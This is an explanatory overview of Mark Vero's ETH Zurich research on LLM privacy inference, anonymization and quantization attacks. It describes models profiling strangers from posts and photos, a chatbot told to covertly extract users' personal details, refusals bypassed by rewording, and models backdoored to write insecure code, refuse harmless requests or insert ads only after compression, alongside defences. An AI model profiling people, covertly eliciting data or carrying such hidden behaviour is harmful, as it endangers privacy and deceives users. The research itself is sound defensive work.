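# Mark Vero's research on language-model security, privacy inference and quantization attacks

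## Who Mark Vero is and what his research assumes

Mark Vero is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland, who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Most of his papers since 2023 concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and his colleagues have shown that an LLM can work out a stranger's age or home city from ordinary writing, that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well until someone compresses it, and that models often leave security holes in the web programs they write.

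Vero is a PhD student of Martin Vechev in the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, part of ETH Zurich's computer science department. He wrote his master's thesis in the same group, according to SRI Lab's *thesis topics* page. Some online profiles list Google next to ETH, probably because he did part of the work for *Honeyval* (2026), by Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, as an intern there. The paper gives only ETH Zurich as his affiliation.

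Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work first and the supervisor last, so author order affects what one can credit to Vero. The *Mark Vero* page on dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists him as second author of *Beyond Memorization*, the paper on inferring personal facts, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, the paper on compressed models. Their first authors are Robin Staab, a fellow PhD student, and Kazuki Egashira, respectively. Vero is first author of BaxBench, the test of model-written code, and of the earlier privacy papers TabLeak and CuTS. His public positions are the recommendations in these papers, which he shares with his co-authors.

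### Models, weights and downloads

An LLM computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a paper Vero co-wrote on testing models against European law, uses the notation p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) for the probability of token n given all the tokens before it. A phone keyboard that offers "you" after "thank" makes the same kind of prediction on a small scale. To produce a whole reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

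An LLM's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. They work a little like the sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk, whose positions together determine how the music sounds, though no single slider holds the melody.

The weights are learned during training, not set by hand. A program runs text through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The gradient is the list of those directions and sizes, with one entry per weight. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so using the model doesn't change them.

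The difference matters for privacy because someone's forum comments can reach a model in two ways. A developer may have included them in the training data, and the model may later reproduce them word for word. Or, after training, a stranger may paste them into a prompt and ask what kind of person wrote them.

Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. People download models to keep sensitive text on their own machines, to avoid paying per request, or to train the model further for a special purpose. But a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is more than many home graphics cards can hold. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes. So people quantize the model, which means rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. They expect the quantized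 model to behave like the original, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* is about an attacker who makes it behave differently.

### Stating what the attacker can do

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A bicycle lock that stops a thief with two minutes and a small bolt cutter may not stop one with a power tool. Security researchers therefore write down what they assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. These assumptions are called a threat model, and results that hold under one threat model may fail under another.

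The results of *Honeyval* depend on its assumptions. The paper tests honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real computer systems so that defenders can watch intruders at work. In these decoys, an LLM makes up the server's replies. Vero and colleagues assume that the decoy has no access to real system resources, so the intruder can never succeed. They also give both the decoy and the intruder the full description of the imitated interface, because they have in mind interfaces that are public or easy to guess. Under these conditions, AI hacking agents sent an average of 78.5 requests per visit to the LLM decoys, compared with 30.7 to simple decoys with fixed rules. An intruder who knew less about the interface might behave differently, so they also ran a version with only part of the description.

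### Private rows from training updates

The attacker in Vero's first privacy paper is weaker and breaks no rules. The paper studies federated learning, which lets hospitals or banks train a model together without pooling their records. Each participant computes a gradient from a batch of rows in its own table and sends only that gradient to a central server. The server's operator combines the gradients, updates the model and sends it back to the participants. This was supposed to keep the records private because they never leave the participant that holds them.

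Other researchers had already recovered photographs and text from such gradients. In *TabLeak*, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022) asked whether tables could be recovered too, since banks and hospitals keep much of their most sensitive data in them. They assume an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator follows the procedure correctly but studies whatever the server receives.

The operator knows the model and the gradient g that a participant sent. The attack starts from made-up rows, computes the gradient g′ that those rows would produce, and adjusts the rows step by step to shrink 1 − cos(g, g′), which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. If the gradients agree closely, the made-up rows tend to resemble the real ones.

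Tables complicate this in two ways. The first is that an age can be adjusted from 40 to 41, but "male" can't be moved slightly towards "female". TabLeak therefore uses proportions during the search, such as 70% one category and 30% the other, and picks the larger at the end. The second, harder problem is that a wrong row, such as "male, 18, white", looks as believable as a right one, while a failed reconstruction of a photograph is visibly noise. To address this, TabLeak repeats the search from 30 random starting points, takes the median of the results, and treats agreement between the runs as a sign that a value is correct.

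The attack's score on Adult, a census dataset, was the share of values it recovered correctly. A number counted as correct if it was close enough to the true value, which for age meant within 4.2 years. The attacker already knew the label that the model was learning to predict for each row.

| Rows behind one gradient | TabLeak | Best earlier attack | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 91.1% | 53.9% |
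| 32 | 79.3% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 62.9% | 61.2% |

Although accuracy in the bottom row is only ten points above guesswork, the attacker can tell which values to trust. Even at 128 rows, TabLeak got over 93% right among the quarter of values on which its runs agreed most, and an attacker can find that quarter without knowing the true data. Some of these values are probably easy to guess because most people share the same entry in those columns, so the figure overstates what the attacker learned from the gradient alone. The paper estimates that such an attack on cooperating US banks would expose at least 65 million of 260 million adults, which is more than the result supports because it treats a quarter of the values as a quarter of the people.

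The defence results are more encouraging than the paper's alarmed tone suggests. When participants added a modest amount of random noise to gradients from 32 rows, the attack's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 58.0%, no better than guessing, while the trained model's accuracy dropped only from 84.6% to 84.4%. Smaller networks also leaked less. However, smaller batches needed more noise, and this simple way of adding noise offers no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy offers one by limiting how much any single record can affect the result, but it often reduces accuracy a lot in practice. Vero and colleagues call for more work on provable defences.

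### Tables of invented people

An organisation could also share a synthetic table, in which no row belongs to a real person. In *CuTS* (2023), Vero, Balunović and Vechev describe a system that generates such tables to the data owner's specification. The owner writes a short program of rules, for instance that nobody under 25 may hold a doctorate or that men and women must have the same average age. A generator first learns to imitate the real table's statistics. It then trains further to reduce a combined penalty, L + λ₁L₁ + … + λₙLₙ, where L measures the distance from the real statistics, each Lᵢ measures how badly the output breaks one rule, and each λᵢ sets how much that rule counts.

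One of the rules requires the system to make a chosen column unpredictable. The authors applied it to sex in the Adult data, then trained a standard classifier on the synthetic table and tested it on real people's data. Its accuracy at predicting sex fell from 83.3% to 50.2%, which is about chance. A classifier trained on the synthetic table to predict salary, the dataset's usual task, still reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for one trained on the real data.

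One point of accuracy is a small loss, but other rules reduced accuracy more. Making salary predictions nearly independent of sex lowered it to 82.1%, and adding differential privacy lowered it further to 80.9%. The coin-toss result came from one type of classifier, so a different type might still find traces of sex in the remaining columns. Differential privacy is the only privacy protection in CuTS that comes with a proof. It limits what the table reveals about any one individual in the original data, but it doesn't guarantee that a whole column can't be guessed.

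### Turning the EU AI Act into tests

Both of those papers define privacy in measurable terms, which legislators rarely do. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", among other things, but engineers cannot test whether something is "appropriate". COMPL-AI attempts to translate the Act's requirements into terms they can test. It was written by researchers from ETH Zurich, the SRI Lab's spin-off company LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, with Vero as one of six lead authors.

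Guldimann and colleagues restated the Act's demands as technical requirements and matched each to existing tests where they could. For example, the Act says that high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. For LLMs, the researchers turned this into a set of prompts designed to make the model abandon its instructions. They found no adequate tool for explainability, so they left that requirement without a test.

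They then ran the suite on twelve models, scoring each test from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 0.84, and two small open models shared the lowest, 0.72. One of those two, Mistral-7B Instruct, scored 0.40 on robustness and safety but 0.98 on societal and environmental well-being, a difference its average doesn't show. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are of little use for judging current ones, and the researchers stress that COMPL-AI is not an official audit tool. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force push the deadlines for many high-risk systems back to 2027 and 2028.

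All twelve models received full marks for protecting personal data because the test detected no memorized personal data in any of them. The test gives a model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it produces a matching detail from its training data, such as an email address. Guldimann and colleagues call current privacy tests simplistic and brittle. Their paper also names inference as a separate privacy risk, in which a model deduces a fact about someone from what they wrote, but the suite doesn't test for this. A model with full marks could therefore still deduce where someone lives from their anonymous comment and reveal it to a stranger.

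## Inferring personal facts from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of how well LLMs can infer personal facts from text. Unlike memorization, inference works on any text in a prompt, so deleting a person's data from the training set doesn't prevent it.

In their best-known example, a forum user complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn that drivers begin from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is the city best known for it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the user was in Melbourne, though the comment names no place.

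The attack takes little skill. The attacker collects a person's posts, pastes them into a fixed prompt that asks for attributes such as age and location, and gets back a guess for each, along with the model's reasoning. An LLM doesn't need the labelled training examples that older profiling software required for every attribute. Staab and colleagues point to earlier research finding that a few facts, such as location, sex and date of birth, are enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. Someone who inferred those facts from an anonymous account could look for a match in public voter records and so link the account's posts to a named person.

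### The Reddit study

To measure the risk, the authors built PersonalReddit, a dataset of 520 public profiles from Reddit, a forum site where most people use pseudonyms, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and, where they could work it out, labelled each person's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. Unlike the models, they could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for the hard cases. The test used the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about.

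Nine models then each made up to three guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were correct for 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income, which had only 40 labels. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion weights and 66% with 70 billion. The authors also looked for signs that the models had memorized the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

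The authors estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time. Those models are now long out of date, so the scores mainly show what anyone with access to GPT-4 could already do in 2023.

An attacker who runs a chatbot can steer conversations to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to be good company while secretly trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 also played the users, with 20 invented profiles and instructions not to reveal private details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. The researchers simulated the users because deceiving real people would have been unethical. Real people might be warier than GPT-4 or far more talkative, so the experiment shows that someone could build such a chatbot but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

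The models rarely refused to profile Reddit users. Llama-2 refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM-2 refused 10.7%. Many of PaLM-2's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a filter unrelated to profiling.

### What the 85% measures

Human readers labelled the 520 Reddit users, and nobody checked the labels with the users. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. If both mistook a tourist for a resident, GPT-4's answer still counted as correct. Human labellers agreed with one another only about 90% of the time, so GPT-4 was already near the highest score this measure allows.

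The figure doesn't apply to a random Reddit user either. The authors drew comments only from 381 forums that were likely to reveal personal facts, and they scored a model only where a labeller had found something. The 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For the rest, the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have guessed right or made something up. The result supports the claim that when a careful reader can work out a fact from someone's posts, GPT-4 usually can too. That matters because much of people's privacy online has depended on nobody bothering to read that carefully.

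A later dataset gives some idea of how reliable the human labels are. Because PersonalReddit describes real people, its creators never released it. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024), which Vero co-wrote, introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 300 invented people and then played them in 103 discussion threads, producing 7,823 comments. Forty participants tried to tell single comments from real Reddit ones and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Because each profile lists the invented person's attributes, the researchers could check human inferences against the truth, and 83% were correct.

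Yukhymenko and colleagues then tested 18 models on the labels that matched the profiles. GPT-4 came first with 76%, and the models ranked in much the same order as on real comments. Scores were about ten points lower than on PersonalReddit, partly because real people sometimes state their age or city outright, which the simulated users were told not to do. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had also written the simulated users' comments.

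### Photographs

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) found much the same with pictures in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, which tested models that take images as well as text. They concentrated on photographs that don't show the person who posted them. In one photograph of a student's room, OpenAI's GPT-4V recognised a logo on the wall as that of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin.

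The researchers labelled images from Reddit using only what the picture showed, then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This is a better check than the text study had, although a wrong label could go unnoticed if the poster never mentioned the subject. GPT-4V scored highest of seven models on the remaining 554 labels, with 77.6% overall and 76.4% on images with no part of the poster visible. It did well on sex (94.5%) and poorly on income (46.3%).

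GPT-4V's 87.0% accuracy on home location is generous, because naming the right country counted as correct even if the label gave a state or city. When the researchers required the state or city in those cases, accuracy was 58.4%, and letting the model zoom in on parts of the picture added 6.5 points. The run took five minutes and cost $12, compared with 40 hours and about $1,400 for the human labelling. GPT-4V refused 54.5% of plainly worded questions, but rewording the request removed nearly all refusals.

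A person's photographs may reveal more together than separately. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduces a system that infers sensitive traits, such as health conditions, by comparing details across several of a person's photographs.

### Why deleting names and places falls short

The usual way to anonymize text is to run software that finds and masks names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues used Azure Language Service, a commercial Microsoft tool, to mask every location, person, organisation, event, date, age and number that it detected in the PersonalReddit comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%, because comments like the one about the hook turn can reveal a location without containing a place name to mask.

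Masking worked best on facts that people had stated directly. It cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9% at the easiest of the five hardness levels, and only from 77.9% to 64.2% at the third. The smallest drop was at the hardest level, from 69.2% to 61.5%. But PersonalReddit has only 23 labels at that level, and the two percentages match nine and eight correct answers out of 13, so the difference may be a single answer. The comparison between the easiest and third levels uses many more labels, so it is better evidence that masking is less effective when the clues are indirect.

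The fourth level was an exception, with a drop of 31.6 points. Those cases often depended on a name that a reader would have to look up, such as that of a local event, and the tool could mask the name.

### Rewriting the text

In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) propose judging an anonymized text by what a strong model can still infer from it. Evaluations usually score masking tools by the share of sensitive words they remove. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, a tool that deletes one of the two ages scores 50%, but a reader can still work out the writer's age from the other.

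They also use this kind of inference to protect the text. One model tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used. Another model uses those inferences to rewrite the revealing passages, and might change "hook turn" to "turn", for example. The first model then tries again on the new version, and the two repeat this process until the first can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

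The authors tested this on 426 of the shorter PersonalReddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. It correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's masking. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments, the attacker's accuracy was 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the attacker's feedback, accuracy after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher.

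Fifty people also rated synthetic comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the rewritten versions 0.73 for preserved meaning and 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.47 and 0.38 for Azure's. They saw texts from only the first three rounds, so the best privacy result, from round five, has no human rating. The score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

The attacker's accuracy was still 41.6%, but the inferences it could still make were often vague. After three rounds, it could name the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking. Some correct answers came from stereotypes. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even when no other clue remains, and it isn't obvious that an anonymizer should have to prevent this.

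Each round cost less than 3.5 US cents per comment. An open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, did nearly as well as GPT-4, so people could anonymize their text without first sending it to a company.

### Independent tests of the anonymizer

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London tested the anonymizer alongside a dozen other tools in *RAT-Bench*. They generated texts, such as transcripts of medical appointments, from US census records with invented names and phone numbers added. An LLM then tried to identify the people from the anonymized versions. A person counted as re-identified if the LLM recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people.

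The anonymizer needs a list of attributes to hide, and its results depended heavily on that list. The table gives the share of people re-identified.

| List given to the anonymizer | Facts stated plainly | Facts in unusual wording | Facts only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Every relevant attribute | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Five of the relevant attributes | 44% | 64% | 22% |
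| A standard tool's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The anonymizer beat every other tool in the benchmark when it had the full list. With an incomplete or general list, it did about as well as some single-prompt rewrites that cost much less to run. This is a practical problem because people often don't know which details give them away. In the last column, which is closest to the hook-turn case, even the full list removed less than half of the risk.

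In *DP-Fusion*, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) object that telling a model to protect privacy when it rewrites a text doesn't guarantee that it will. They had a model paraphrase court documents with this instruction. An attacker who knew the model and the rest of the document then picked the right hidden detail out of five candidates up to 63% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test used a single paraphrase and a very well-informed attacker, so it doesn't measure how well repeated inference and rewriting would protect a text. But neither method offers a guarantee, and Staab and colleagues accept that their anonymizer is only as good as the model that plays the attacker and that a stronger one might find more.

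The alternative that Thareja and colleagues propose provably limits how much sensitive words can influence the paraphrase. For each token, the model computes one set of probabilities with the sensitive words included, p₁, and another without them, p₀. The system samples from the mixture λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₀, with λ as large as possible while the mixture stays within a fixed distance of p₀. However, the proof covers only words that someone has marked as sensitive, and few people would think to mark a phrase like "hook turn".

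### Agents that search the web

The models in the 2023 study worked only from the comments. An agent, meaning an LLM that can use tools and choose its next step, can also search the web and combine what it finds. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. Academics put a lot about themselves online, so the agents would probably find less about most other people.

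That attacker starts with a name, but agents can also start with anonymous text and try to identify its author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to link pseudonymous accounts to real identities, and concluded that a pseudonym gives no meaningful protection.

The anonymizer offers some protection against such agents. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, selected 53 of 1,250 published interviews about how professionals use AI. In each of the 53, an agent had already picked out a specific person or small group. They anonymized these interviews and tested whether agents built on three different models could identify the interviewees. Depending on the model, the agents identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 when the text was masked with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft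 tool, and between 10 and 12 when it was processed with the ETH group's anonymizer.

The researchers' own system, AURA, reduced this to between 0 and 7. A model with web search first decides which details of each interview could identify someone, and AURA then uses the ETH group's loop to find risky passages. When AURA was limited to the ETH group's fixed list of eight attributes, the agents identified between 3 and 14. Like the Imperial College result, this suggests that deciding what to hide matters more for privacy than how the text is rewritten. AURA also kept between 72% and 76% of the information that a researcher might want from the interviews, compared with 66% for the ETH anonymizer and 96% for Presidio.

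### Refusals and the call for wider protection

Whether a newer model refuses to profile someone depends a good deal on how the request reaches it. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often declined to guess a person's attributes, and used the older GPT-4.1 as their attacker. Li and colleagues, however, saw no refusals from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its "deep research" mode, but only 3.3% when it ran inside their own agent. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block such attacks, because each step is an innocent-looking request to summarise, search or rank something.

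In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues call for a debate about privacy that looks beyond memorization and leads to wider protection. They ask providers to train models to decline invasive requests, and researchers to build stronger anonymizers. Tömekçe and colleagues add that regulators should prepare legal instruments and that social media platforms should warn their users. The EU's data protection regulation already covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a home city that a model has deduced.

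Of these proposals, better anonymizers have the most supporting evidence, and training models to refuse has the least. But an anonymizer only helps people who use it before they post. It can't change copies of old comments that others have already collected, and the researchers obtained PersonalReddit from such copies.

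## Models that turn harmful when compressed

Many people run an open model only in quantized form, but its published test scores often come from the full-precision original. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed that a dishonest publisher can make the two versions behave very differently.

### How different models end up with the same compressed copy

For example, a block might contain the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The software divides them by the largest, 0.8, to get 1, 0.375 and −0.125. It then rounds each result to the nearest of five allowed values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these by 0.8, so the weights become 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The method saves memory because the computer stores only a short code for each weight and one scale, here 0.8, for the whole block. Real formats use larger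 blocks and more values, up to 16 at 4 bits per weight and 256 at 8 bits.

With 0.8 fixed, any second weight between 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and any third weight between −0.2 and 0.2 becomes 0. A model with weights 0.8, 0.55 and 0.15 therefore has the same quantized copy as one with 0.8, 0.25 and −0.15, although the two would give different outputs in full precision.

Likewise, many different full-precision models with billions of weights quantize to the same model. Some of them may behave well even if the quantized model is harmful, so testing the original doesn't show that the compressed copy is safe. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that every harmful copy has a well-behaved original, but Egashira and colleagues found one for each model and type of harm they tried.

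### What the 2024 attack achieved

The attacker in this study uploads a full-precision model to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face and has no control over what happens next. The harmful behaviour appears when a user quantizes the model with ordinary software. Egashira and colleagues tried three kinds of harm: insecure code, refusals of harmless requests, and mentions of McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the quantized format with the largest effect for each.

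| Model and behaviour | Untouched model | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b: secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2b: unwarranted refusals | 0.20% | 0.73% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-2b: brand mentions | 0% | 0.13% | 74.7% |

In full precision, the attacked StarCoder model wrote secure code more often than the original, so a security-conscious programmer might have preferred it. The 2.8% figure comes from test prompts that covered only four kinds of Python vulnerability, so it doesn't describe all the code the model would write.

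Ordinary benchmark scores changed much less. On HumanEval, a test of programming ability, the original StarCoder model scored 20.2%, the attacked one 23.6% and its quantized copy 19.8%. Safety training didn't prevent the attack. Phi-3, a small safety-trained Microsoft model, mentioned the brand in 0.27% of its answers in full precision and 72.3% after quantization.

The models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and the attack covered only three simple rounding methods (LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4). Many people use more complex methods that adjust the rounding to each model, and in 2024 it was unclear whether those were safer.

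### Newer formats and other ways to change a model

Vero and his colleagues have since extended the attack to several of those methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked nine formats from GGUF, a family popular for running models at home. A Llama 3.1 model in their study wrote secure code 100% of the time in full precision but only 11% to 44% of the time once quantized. In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) achieved high success rates on AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's I-quants, on which earlier attacks had failed.

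Like quantization, pruning and fine-tuning can activate hidden behaviour. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* for pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights. Planted content appeared in up to 99.5% of answers. *Watch your steps* (2025) demonstrated it for fine-tuning, in which users train a downloaded model further on their own harmless data. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that hidden behaviour can also survive distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one, with success rates of up to about 60% in the small model.

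Other groups have confirmed the threat from quantization, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached 86.0% for unwarranted refusals and 92.4% for advertisements. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) followed the 2024 attack on Gemma-2b and found the brand name in 80% to 93% of answers, depending on the format. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) ran the 2024 attack on four other small models. It planted the brand name in only 16% to 38% of answers, but made the same models comply with harmful requests 82% to 89% of the time.

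### Testing the version that will run

The most direct defence, and the one Egashira and colleagues recommend above all, is to test the quantized model itself before relying on it. The test has to use the exact format the user will run. In *Mind the Gap*, one attacked Llama model mentioned the brand in 23.9% of its answers in one 3-bit format and 85.9% in one 5-bit format, so testing only the 3-bit version would have understated the problem in the 5-bit one.

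*AGENTQ* (2026), a paper on attacks against LLM agents, recommends running the same model in full precision and under each quantization setting, and treating any difference in behaviour as a warning. In its case study, two online services loaded the same 9-billion-weight model file and differed only in their quantization setting. The agent behaved normally at 16 bits and carried out the attack at 4 bits. Checking that the download was complete and unaltered wouldn't have revealed the problem, since both services used the same file.

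But a test can only reveal behaviour that its inputs trigger. Someone who ran HumanEval on the quantized StarCoder model would have seen a normal score and missed the insecure code. The attacks in *AGENTQ* are even harder to find because they need both quantization and a trigger in the text that the agent reads. Without the trigger, none of the six models tested chose the tool the attacker wanted. A tester who used only ordinary requests would probably have passed them all, so the paper advises combining the comparison with a search for triggers.

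False alarms are also a problem, because harmless models change a little when quantized. If a model words its answer to the same question differently after quantization, that doesn't show it has become harmful. A useful comparison would look for more serious changes, such as new security flaws, refusals or unrequested product recommendations.

### What model-sharing platforms could check

Most people who download a model won't run a security evaluation first. Egashira and colleagues therefore ask platforms such as Hugging Face to test uploaded models in quantized form, and to set guidelines for developers to report how their models behave after quantization. In 2024 they wrote that thorough checks of this kind were "entirely absent" from popular platforms.

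A platform could protect everyone who downloads a model by checking its quantized copy once. With simple formats, the platform would have to make that copy itself, because users normally quantize models on their own machines. GGUF models are easier to check because the platform already holds the file that people will run, usually made and uploaded by someone other than the developer. Hugging Face had over 70,000 models in the GGUF formats that *Mind the Gap* studied, so any such check would have to be automatic.

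Whoever quantizes the model must also use trustworthy software. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants hidden behaviour during quantization by controlling whether weights round up or down, so the original model can be harmless. Testing the quantized copy still makes sense, but repairing only the original before quantization won't help if the attacker controls the quantization software.

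### Looking for warning signs in the weights

A platform might also screen models without running them, by measuring how much their weights can change without changing the quantized model. In the rounding example, the largest weight sets the scale, so doubling it from 0.8 to 1.6 would double this range for the other weights. Egashira and colleagues found that the range averaged 0.00075 in Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, and 0.00044 in StarCoder-1b. The attack also had more effect on Phi-2, whose code security differed by up to 80.1 percentage points between full precision and a quantized format, compared with 56.3 for StarCoder-1b.

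This suggests that a model's weights can indicate how easy it would be to attack, though they don't show whether anyone has attacked it. The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only two models, which differ in many other ways. Egashira and colleagues also suggest that developers could train models to keep their weights small, which would narrow the ranges, but they didn't test this.

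Seo and colleagues found a more specific sign in three attacked models they examined closely. Quantization changed the outputs of these models' internal layers more than it did in clean versions of the same models, and the changes were concentrated in a few patterns. However, the researchers needed the clean versions to see this, and someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

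### Adding noise before rounding

Another defence is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing. In the example, a weight of 0.58 rounds to 0.4, but adding 0.03 makes it 0.61, which rounds to 0.8. If this happens to enough weights, the quantized model is no longer the one the attacker prepared. Small random changes usually do little damage to a model that hasn't been tampered with, so it should keep its abilities.

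Egashira and colleagues tried this on the attacked Phi-2 with 8-bit quantization. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the random numbers, roughly their typical size.

| Noise level | Secure code, quantized | HumanEval, quantized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

With noise of 0.001, the quantized model wrote secure code almost as often as the full-precision one and lost little ability. This may be because the ranges are about 0.00075 wide, so noise of 0.001 pushes many weights out of them, while noise of 0.0001 leaves most weights inside. With noise of 0.01, the model could hardly program any more, so its high security score meant little.

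The right amount of noise differs from model to model. In *Mind the Gap*, a level of 0.001 worked well for Qwen2.5-3B in GGUF formats. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably reduced the model's abilities. The researchers found these levels by trying several and measuring code security after each, which was possible because they knew what the attack did. A user who doesn't know what to look for can measure only the loss of ability. Such a user could reasonably add as much noise as the model tolerates, but this gives no assurance that the attack is gone.

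Other groups' results with noise are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that noise of 0.001 raised code security in an attacked StarCoder-1b from 2.7% to 48.4% at 8 bits, close to its full-precision score of 49%. In the 4-bit NF4 format, noise raised it from 4.7% to 63.9%, still well short of 79.7% in full precision. Seo and colleagues tested noise against three attacks on simple formats and four small models. Noise of 0.001 kept the attacks' average success rate below 11% in every combination, but noise of 0.0001 left it as high as 47.6% in one.

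Noise was much less effective against the attack from *Widening the Gap*. In the eight test cases where that attack worked, Seo and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 68.2% without a defence and 58.7% with noise of 0.001. So noise can work for GGUF formats at a carefully chosen level, but it isn't a general defence against attacks on newer formats.

### Repairing the model more precisely

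Two defences from 2026 use the difference between the full-precision and quantized weights instead of random numbers. One of them, QVec by Yang and colleagues, starts from the shift caused by rounding, δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the full-precision weights and Q(W) the quantized ones. It moves the full-precision weights slightly in the opposite direction, to W − αδ, and then quantizes the result; α sets how far the weights move.

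For example, a weight of 0.58 rounds to 0.4, so its shift is −0.18. With α = 0.3, QVec moves the weight to 0.634, which rounds to 0.8. QVec therefore pushes weights near the edge of their rounding range across it. Noise also pushes some weights across, but QVec determines the direction in which they move.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, QVec reduced brand mentions in Gemma-2b to 0.07% in all three simple formats. It also raised StarCoder-1b's code security to between 77% and 90%, higher than noise did. But in the FP4 format, the attacked Gemma model still refused 10.3% of harmless requests after QVec, compared with 3.7% after noise. Seo and colleagues found that QVec with a fixed α of 0.3 lowered their four models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by between 5 and 11 points.

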